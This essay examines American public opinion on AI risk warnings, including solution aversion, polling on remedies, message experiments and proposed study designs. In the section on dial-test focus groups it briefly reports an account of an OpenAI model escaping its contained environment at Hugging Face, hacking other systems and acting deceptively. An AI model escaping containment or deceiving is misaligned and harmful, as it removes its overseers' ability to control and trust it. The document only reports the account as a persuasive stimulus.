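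If someone's favourable view of AI is only a prior opinion, a warning should make her somewhat more worried, even if she remains less worried than others. Suppose she sees a 10 percent chance that AI will eliminate most office jobs in her town within five years, her neighbour sees a 50 percent chance, and both give the warning a likelihood ratio of 3. By Bayes' rule, her estimate rises to 25 percent and her neighbour's to 75 percent. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 50, but the warning hasn't backfired, because both estimates rose.

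A prior opinion can still contribute to a backfire by making a claim seem implausible. Someone who knows from daily use that chatbots often fail at simple tasks may stop trusting a campaign after hearing its warning that chatbots will replace her whole department by spring.

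## Which remedies for AI risk people resist

Solution aversion requires a remedy that people dislike, and no remedy for AI risk is as familiar as carbon taxes are for climate change. Campaigners, companies and politicians have proposed several, so a warning may make one reader think of a new federal agency, another of a treaty with China, and a third of no remedy at all.

### Six remedies and the values they offend

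The table lists the main proposals. The last column is a prediction from the values involved, which polls can partly check.

| Remedy | Value it may offend | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety tests and reporting of accidents | Freedom to sell a product without official approval | Supporters of free markets and small government |
| Legal liability for harm | Freedom to experiment without fear of lawsuits | Small firms, and programmers who give their models away |
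| A pause in building more powerful AI | Technological progress and national strength | Technology enthusiasts, and people worried about China |
| Limits on computing power | Property rights and privacy | Libertarians, and owners of data centres |
| An international agreement | National sovereignty | Nationalists, and people who fear world government |
| Companies regulating themselves | Fairness and democratic control | The left, and others who distrust large firms |

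Someone who dislikes one of these remedies may accept another. A supporter of free markets might hate waiting for an agency's approval but not mind liability, because courts step in only after someone has been harmed and leave companies to decide how to prevent harm. If she thinks of liability when she reads a warning, she has little reason to doubt the danger.

Limits on computing power raise fears of surveillance, because a government can't enforce a limit without knowing who owns the most advanced chips and roughly what the owners use them for. A worldwide limit would probably also need inspectors with access to other countries' data centres, which some people would see as a step towards world government.

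People on the left are usually more comfortable with regulation, but some fear that safety rules will protect the largest companies from competition. For example, if every new model had to pass tests costing $5 million, a giant firm could easily afford them, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank might close. Others on the left worry that rules against future catastrophes will distract from the discrimination and job losses that AI may already be causing.

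### What Democrats and Republicans support

Most of these remedies are popular with both parties when pollsters describe them in general terms. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters. The table combines results from both surveys.

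| Remedy | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for AI that makes decisions about people's lives | 2025 | 81% | 84% |
| A treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 2025 | 77% | 75% |
| Mandatory safety standards rather than no regulation | 2026 | 82% | 77% |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 2026 | 88% | 83% |
| Standards led by government rather than companies | 2026 | 67% | 61% |
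| National-security testing of the most capable models | 2026 | 56% | 65% |
| Controls on exporting AI to adversaries | 2026 | 61% | 72% |
| Coordinating standards with allies | 2026 | 55% | 49% |

The 2026 survey included only about 339 Republicans. If it included a similar number of Democrats, a gap between the parties would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and only the 2026 gap on export controls would be clearly larger than chance would produce. Still, Republicans in the survey gave more support than Democrats to remedies described in terms of national security. Export controls and government testing both restrict private companies, which Republicans are supposed to dislike. Kahan's explanation of the nuclear power experiment might apply here too, since what a remedy stands for can matter more than how much it interferes with business.

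The AI Policy Institute has a stake in these results. According to its *New Polling* (2026), it argues for public oversight of AI and has a sister organization that promotes such oversight. But its questions were not obviously one-sided, because most paired a remedy with the strongest objection to it.

The Maryland researchers had participants read a briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the claims that caution would hurt innovation and that private companies could respond to risks faster than the government. Even so, 79 percent supported the tests. Many people evidently find the free-market objection convincing but don't dislike the remedy enough to reject it, so they would have little reason to avoid it by denying the risk.

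A pause is more divisive, and its popularity depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. In a September 2026 poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

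Those last two wishes are hard to reconcile, so fear of China could plausibly make people averse to a pause. A voter who believes that slowing down would hand military power to China may find it more comfortable to think that AI isn't very dangerous. Republicans are more likely to be in this position because they care more than Democrats about competing with China. But Gallup found that 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. TIME reported a 2024 poll in which 75 percent of each party preferred a careful, controlled approach over racing ahead.

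Fear of world government doesn't seem widespread either. The treaty in the Maryland survey would have created an international agency to enforce it, and three quarters of Republicans approved. But that treaty covered only weapons, and Americans are less enthusiastic about international rules for AI in general. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. People preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, and Americans shared this preference. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa favoured international ones.

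Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left-wing and right-wing participants made much the same choices. Their comparison pools several countries, so Americans could still be divided, but they found no sign of a general right-wing aversion to regulating AI.

Self-regulation is the least popular of the six remedies for which these polls give a figure. Only 24 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred standards led by companies. Stopping states from regulating the companies is also unpopular, even among Republicans, who opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws by 50 to 31 percent in a poll by an advocacy group for children, reported in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.

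All of this evidence concerns remedies in the abstract. Someone who supports "safety standards" may dislike the actual law once it has a price, an enforcement agency and a politician's name attached. The polls also include little about liability or limits on computing power. The AI Policy Institute compared the parties on 15 measures, none of which was a domestic limit on computing power or a right to sue AI companies. Even a remedy with 80 percent support has opponents, who could react against a warning that mentions it.

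A message about a near threat may bring to mind a less divisive remedy than one about a distant threat. A warning about local office jobs suggests protecting workers, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to make that a high priority. A warning about human extinction is more likely to suggest a pause or a treaty. However, a warning about a data centre's water use, which is also a near threat, would suggest reducing AI's environmental harm, and the parties disagree more about whether that should be a priority than they do about protecting workers.

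### Public arguments from the remedy to the risk

People who believe a risk is serious can still argue that a proposed remedy would do more harm than the risk itself. President Trump's concern that slowing AI development would help China, which the Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026, is one such argument. Someone could believe every warning about AI and still agree with him, because they think a dangerous technology is safer in American hands.

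Trump's description of AI warnings as a hoax, by contrast, is a claim about the risk itself. The combination resembles solution aversion, but it doesn't show whether his opinion of the risk or of the remedies came first.

Other opponents argue that a warning is false or exaggerated because of who would gain from the remedy. The clearest example comes from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature", as 404 Media reported. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for state regulations that he thought were damaging start-ups.

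Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Sacks disliked the regulations and discounted the warning, as solution aversion would predict. But his distrust could also be reasoned, because a company that expects rules to burden its rivals more than itself has a motive to exaggerate. If a reader sees a 20 percent chance that AI poses a serious danger, and thinks Anthropic would give its warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, then the warning is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and her estimate should rise to about 27 percent. Her suspicion is a good reason to raise her estimate by less, but not to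 conclude that the danger is unreal.

If Sacks's readers also dismissed the same warning from a scientist with nothing to gain, distrust of Anthropic couldn't explain it.

On the left, the equivalent complaint is that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies by distracting from what they are doing now. In March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues argued along similar lines that an open letter calling for a six-month pause dwelt on imagined dangers and ignored present harms. They also called for regulation that would force companies to be more open, so dislike of regulation can't easily explain their doubts.

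The evidence suggests that warnings of catastrophe don't distract people from AI's current harms. In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, researchers at the University of Zurich found that people remained highly concerned about those harms after reading dramatic warnings about the future. But the experiments tested the public, and people who complain about distraction are often worried about legislators, who have limited time and may pass only one AI law.

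Most people who suspect the industry's motives seem to reach a different conclusion than Sacks did. In June 2026, 43 percent of Americans thought that rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and only 9 percent thought they would mainly protect the public. But 89 percent in the same poll wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*. Many must have both distrusted the companies and wanted the reviews. They may have seen the companies' self-interest as a reason for outside control.

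### Politicians' forecasts and promises

Surveys and public arguments can't show how a message that includes a remedy affects people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Rockwool Foundation's research institute in Berlin, reports the experiment that comes closest to testing this. In October and November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a short statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing.

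The optimistic politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. A balanced politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. None of them belonged to a named party.

In the control group, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points.

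| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

So the pessimistic warning, with its promise of government protection, increased support for government action. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology, although critics would expect supporters of free markets to react against the warning. They also measured worldviews on scales derived from Kahan's work. Among the 5,303 individualists, those who read the pessimistic statement were 1.8 points more willing than the control group to sign the pessimistic petition. The margin of error is about 2.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or a fall of up to about 1 point, but a large backfire is unlikely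 on this measure.

Most of the increase in concern about job losses came from people who were initially optimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic forecast conflicted most with their views, yet they moved towards it.

General demand for intervention didn't consistently match support for particular remedies. Participants could choose any of nine policies, some of which would promote technology (tax credits for innovation), some restrain it (a tax on robots, stricter regulation or breaking up large technology firms), and some compensate or retrain workers. The optimistic and balanced statements each raised support for tax credits by more than 3 points. Support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. But all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps any mention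 of the subject makes people think the government should act.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found that the statements no longer had a detectable effect on their policy views.

The experiment can't test solution aversion directly because each politician's forecast and promise changed together. The gloomy forecast always came with a promise to protect workers, so the promise could have put some people off while the forecast alarmed them more. Battiston and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to lose their own job to technology within five years. The answers didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a statement about the whole economy apparently did little to make the threat feel personal.

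### Varying the remedy and nothing else

No published experiment seems to have kept an AI threat the same, changed only the remedy, and measured how strongly people believed in the threat. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse, whether beliefs about the risk affect support for a remedy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust and perceived risk predict support for regulating AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of their 2,142 American participants that AI was good for the environment and others that it was bad. Those who read the positive message became less supportive of regulation.

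These studies leave open whether people who want fewer rules talk themselves into seeing less danger.

Researchers could adapt Campbell and Kay's experiment on global warming to find out which remedies for AI risk people resist. Participants would read that an independent panel of scientists sees a 10 percent chance that an AI system will cause a disaster killing at least 100,000 people within ten years. Each group would then read about a different proposed remedy.

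| Group | Forecast | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | 10 percent | None |
| C | 10 percent | A federal licence for every advanced AI system |
| D | 10 percent | Safety standards set by private insurers |
| E | 10 percent | A treaty with international inspectors |

Comparing opponents of regulation in groups C and D would repeat Campbell and Kay's comparison. Group B would show whether a difference came from dislike of the licence or enthusiasm for the insurers, a distinction the original experiment couldn't make. The message in group C would have backfired only if opponents of regulation in that group saw less danger than those in group A. People on the left might dislike leaving safety to insurers, so group D would also test whether they show solution aversion too.

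Participants should give their own estimate of the chance of a disaster, from 0 to 100 percent, instead of saying whether they agree with the panel. They should also estimate what the chance would be if nobody adopted any remedy. Otherwise, a person who trusts insurers to keep AI safe might give a low figure because she expects them to succeed, and researchers would mistake her confidence in the remedy for doubt about the threat.

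Someone other than the panel should propose the remedy, so that participants have less reason to suspect the scientists of exaggerating the danger to get it adopted. The researchers should also ask participants how much they trust the panel.

Such an experiment, with five groups, would need about 7,750 people. By the earlier calculation, detecting a party difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 3,100 people, or 1,550 per group.

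The researchers would also need to check in advance that some participants dislike each remedy. Most Republicans support safety testing, so if a message proposing it left their belief in the danger unchanged, the result would provide very little evidence about solution aversion. A licence that companies must renew every year, with an inspector on site and a fee that raises prices for customers, would be a harder test.

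## Tests of near and distant AI risk messages on different audiences

Several message tests help show whether a near AI threat provokes more resistance than a distant one, which can't be inferred from the remedies people dislike. But most of the researchers wanted to know what influences the average reader, so there are few results by party or by attitude to technology.

### Six themes ranked by Americans

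In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity). Each participant chose 15 times which messages were most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons scored in the middle. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall.

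According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the results section it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34 and messages about mental health among people aged 35 to 44, while people aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs.

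The messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, which was the only political difference in the results. Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic danger that few Americans have experienced, so Trump voters don't seem to dismiss every warning of an AI catastrophe. The result also fits the polls in which Republicans supported remedies described in terms of national security more than Democrats did.

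Two messages can rank in the same order in both parties even if they backfire in one of them. Suppose a message about jobs makes Democrats 10 points more willing to act and Republicans 5 points less willing, while a message about extinction makes Democrats 5 points more willing and Republicans 10 points less willing. The jobs message would rank above the extinction message in both parties.

The themes differ in the kind of harm and the remedy it suggests, as well as in nearness, and nearness does not seem to have decided the ranking. Mental health did worse than weapons of mass destruction, even though many people know someone whose mental health has suffered and hardly anyone has seen such a weapon. This was mainly because of one message, in which a user said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked mental health as the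 most motivating theme about as often as they picked it as the least. So wording could change a theme's rank without making the threat any nearer.

Stated willingness to act may also be a poor predictor of action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues also surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and identified a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites. These people use AI a lot and are more willing than average to trust it with their money or with mentoring their children, but they are unusually worried about its effect on their jobs. This doesn't show that enthusiasts in general are worried, because the researchers sorted people into 20 groups and singled out five partly because they were concerned about AI or their jobs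 were exposed to it. They ran the survey four months before the message test, so it also can't show how these enthusiasts respond to a warning.

### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

*Future Shock or Future Shrug* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) was a cleaner test of nearness because it kept the harm the same and changed only the date. The study included 2,440 American adults. In March 2024, three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no forecast.

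Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but a nearer date generally didn't make them more concerned than a later one. A nearer date also didn't increase support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income.

UC Merced, Menon's university, reports in *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible. A reader in March 2024 who thought it absurd that AI would replace nurses by 2026 had a reason to discount that forecast, whatever her politics. Some readers may find a near date easier to believe now, so the result might not hold today. It also doesn't establish that the 2060 forecast raised worry more than the 2026 one, since the two effects may not differ significantly.

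Choi found more support for proximity messages in an experiment published in 2023. People saw greater risks from AI, but not greater benefits, when they read that its effects would come in the near future rather than the more distant future.

All these results are averages, which could hide a backfire in one group. If the 2026 forecast had raised worry by 0.15 standard deviations among Democrats and lowered it by as much among Republicans, the two effects would have differed by 0.30, slightly less than Menon and Zhang's experiment could reliably detect.

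*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported the Zurich headline experiments described earlier, which varied the harm as well as its distance. In comments to the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that warnings of a distant catastrophe don't "automatically" crowd out present problems. A campaigner who plans to send one message about extinction and another about jobs therefore has little reason to fear that the first will undermine the second, but this finding doesn't show whether either message divides the parties.

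### Articles for and against AI

Another American experiment, in May 2024, gave all participants a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group of 1,330 read nothing more, while 829 people also read a mock news article about AI's benefits and 877 read one about its risks. The articles were a little over 400 words long and covered the same subjects. On education, for example, the first promised lessons tailored to each student, and the second warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

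The table shows how each article changed people's answers, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Article about benefits | Article about risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected AI to improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Thought the benefits outweighed the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Wanted federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Trusted science to solve problems | No significant change | −0.22 |

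The researchers recommended studying differences between demographic groups, but the average effects already limit how badly the article about risks could have backfired. If half the participants belonged to each party, and members of one party came to expect more good from AI after reading about its risks, members of the other would have had to move more than 1.6 points in the opposite direction to produce an average of −0.80. That would be an extraordinary effect for one article on a scale that spans only 6 points.

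The result for regulation is easier to reconcile with a backfire. If support had fallen by 0.10 points in one party and risen by 0.52 in the other, the average change would still have been +0.21. People in the first party would then have become less supportive of regulation, even though they probably saw AI as more dangerous than before.

The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article or failed an attention check. The two groups that read articles ended up 38 and 34 percent smaller than the control group. If all three groups started at the same size, many of the missing people had probably skimmed the article, and removing them could have hidden some resistance, as in the 63-country trial.

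A shorter warning had a much smaller effect. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 55 percent of people supported developing AI after reading one sentence about its dangers, including the end of humanity, compared with 58 percent of those who read no such message. This small difference is in the direction a campaigner would want. A message about extinction can rank below every other message tested without backfiring on average.

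### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that provide the most direct comparison of conservatives and liberals. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they follow a message to show how they feel about each part. Engagious, a communications firm, ran one round of tests in late July 2026 and another in August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

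The script began with current worries, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to possible catastrophes and finally to six policy measures. In July, the script based its case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. The account persuaded both conservatives and liberals, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

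At least three things could explain the difference between the rounds. One is that the break-in had really happened, so it was evidence that AI systems can do such things, whereas a forecast requires people to trust someone's judgement about the future. On this explanation, the break-in reduced psychological distance by making the danger seem less hypothetical.

Nearness in time could also explain it, since the break-in happened that summer and the executives were talking about the future. But the break-in wasn't near in other ways. It happened to a technology company that many participants had probably never heard of, and it didn't threaten their homes or jobs.

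Alternatively, conservatives may have suspected the executives of exaggerating for commercial reasons, as David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing, whereas the break-in didn't depend on the executives' word. But in the 2026 polling described earlier, Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in AI companies. If distrust of the industry were the whole reason for rejecting the warnings, liberals should have been harder to convince. Perhaps liberals thought that executives who warn about their own product must mean it.

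An experimenter could separate these explanations by having Altman tell some people the story of the break-in and an unnamed narrator tell it to others. Further groups could hear that the break-in happened last month, that it happened ten years ago, or that experts think it could happen next month.

Conservatives in the focus groups accepted regulation grudgingly. They distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". The measures in the script included requiring companies to report worrying incidents and to have a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently.

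In July, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This makes it harder to explain by solution aversion why some conservatives doubted the executives' warnings, because they already supported these measures. They might still have doubted the warnings because they had a more sweeping remedy in mind.

Some conservative men worried that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, but most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. They seem to have wanted a remedy that covered both countries, and didn't treat the lack of one as a reason to dismiss the danger.

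The July script also claimed that AI is making people dumber, a threat very close to the participants. The claim did poorly because people who used AI could check it against their own experience and didn't think AI had made them dumber, although they worried about its effect on children. They seem to have rejected the claim because it was implausible to them, as can happen with a flood map, rather than out of loyalty to technology. This may be a common problem for messages about near threats aimed at regular users.

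The focus groups are useful for generating explanations, but they are weak evidence of what persuades conservatives in general. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or what scores they gave, and there was no control group. The firm also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. In August it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim about people becoming dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Either change could have made participants more receptive to the rest of the script. These changes made sense because Engagious was trying to find a persuasive case for safety rules, but they made the two rounds harder to compare.

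### Which of these tests could have detected a party difference

The earlier rule about sample sizes shows what these studies could have found if they had compared two parties of equal size. The calculation for the focus groups assumes ten people in each of the eight sessions. The last row is for the experiment in which fictitious politicians made forecasts about AI and automation.

| Comparison | People compared | Smallest party difference with 80% power, in standard deviations |
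|---|---|---|
| July and August focus groups | 80 (assumed) | 1.25 |
| One job-loss date and no forecast | about 1,220 | 0.32 |
| Article about AI's risks and no article | 2,207 | 0.24 |
| One politician's statement and no statement | about 5,700 | 0.15 |

Focus groups of that size could reliably detect only a very large difference. The experiments with job-loss dates and articles could detect a moderate difference, and the one with politicians could detect a fairly small one. This last experiment found no significant differences by ideology, which is the best evidence so far that warnings about AI and jobs don't divide Americans, Germans and Italians strongly along political lines. But it didn't compare near and distant versions of the same threat, and these studies have barely tested whether nearness itself divides the parties.

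The calculation is different for the ranking of 18 messages because every participant judged all six themes. If half the 1,063 participants had voted for Trump, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations between his voters' scores for a theme and everyone else's. That is enough to compare the two groups' preferences, but a ranking can't show whether a message backfired.

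### An experiment that varies the threat and the remedy

None of these tests varied the nearness of an AI threat separately from its remedy. An experiment could do so with four messages about the same danger, such as a failure of hospital AI systems that closes emergency departments for a week. An independent panel would put the chance of this happening within five years at 10 percent. The near messages would be about hospitals in the reader's state and the distant ones about hospitals in Australia.

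Half the readers of each version would read about a proposal to require American AI companies to hold a federal licence, with annual inspections and a fee that raises prices for customers. The other half would read about a proposal to have private insurers set safety standards for those companies. As in the experiment on remedies alone, someone other than the panel would make the proposal, and a control group would read nothing.

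Everyone would then answer the same questions about AI in general, because concern about a hospital nearby isn't comparable with concern about one in Australia. They would estimate the chance of an AI disaster, rate how worried they were from 0 to 100, and say which policies they supported. The researchers should keep inattentive readers in the analysis and run all the groups at the same time, so that a real incident in the news would affect every group equally.

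The participants should include equal numbers of Republican tech enthusiasts, Republican tech sceptics, Democratic tech enthusiasts and Democratic tech sceptics. If most enthusiasts belonged to one party, the researchers could mistake an effect of tech attitudes for an effect of party. They should identify enthusiasts by asking about new technology in general, since many people who use AI every day aren't enthusiastic about it.

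The table gives invented results for Republican tech enthusiasts, supposing that most of them dislike the licence, are happy with the insurers' standards, and have friends who would think less of them for worrying about AI. Their worry averages 40 without a message.

| If this explanation is right | Distant, licence | Distant, insurers | Near, licence | Near, insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unusual resistance | 43 | 43 | 46 | 46 |
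| Identity-protective cognition | 39 | 39 | 35 | 35 |
| Solution aversion | 41 | 45 | 36 | 49 |
| People rely more on their values when a threat is distant | 37 | 37 | 44 | 44 |

The critics of proximity messages would be right about this audience if the results matched either of the middle two rows. In both, the near message with the licence leaves people less worried than either no message or the distant version. The advice to campaigners would depend on which row matched, because offering a different remedy would help much only if solution aversion caused the backfire.

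Comparing enthusiasts with sceptics would show whether liking technology works as an identity or only as a prior opinion. Enthusiasts should become more worried after each message if it is a prior opinion, as in the first row, but less worried after the near messages if it is an identity, especially if their friends and colleagues share their enthusiasm.

Real results would be harder to interpret, partly because distrust of the panel could produce the same pattern as identity-protective cognition. To distinguish the two, the researchers should ask people a week before the experiment how much they trust such panels and whether their friends would disapprove of worrying about AI. If worry falls among people who trust the panel but expect disapproval, distrust is an unlikely explanation.

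People can also react to a remedy because of what it means to their group, as Kahan argued about nuclear power, so a difference in their responses to the licence and the insurers wouldn't by itself prove solution aversion. The advance survey should ask people what they think of each remedy and what they believe most members of their party think. The most informative participants would be Republicans who like the licence but believe that other Republicans hate it. If the licence makes them doubt the danger, they are probably responding to their group rather than to their own dislike of the remedy.

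This design needs a large sample because the main prediction of solution aversion is about a difference between two differences. In the invented results, changing the remedy makes a difference of 4 points when the threat is distant and 13 when it is near, so nearness adds 9. With N people divided equally among the four messages, the standard error of such an estimate is 4/√N standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, the experiment needs:

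N = (4 × 2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 3,136

Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the parties in that effect takes four times as many people, or 12,544. Adding a control group as large as each message group brings the total to 15,680. Each of the four audiences would then have 784 people per message and 784 in the control group, enough to detect a backfire of about 0.14 standard deviations within one audience. If the standard deviation were 25 points, that would be a fall of 3.5 points, slightly smaller than the falls of 4 and 5 points after the near message with the licence in the invented results.

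Researchers who could recruit only a quarter of that sample, 3,920 people, could study Republican tech enthusiasts alone. They could test whether a near threat with a disliked remedy backfires in that audience, but not whether party or enthusiasm for technology caused any backfire.
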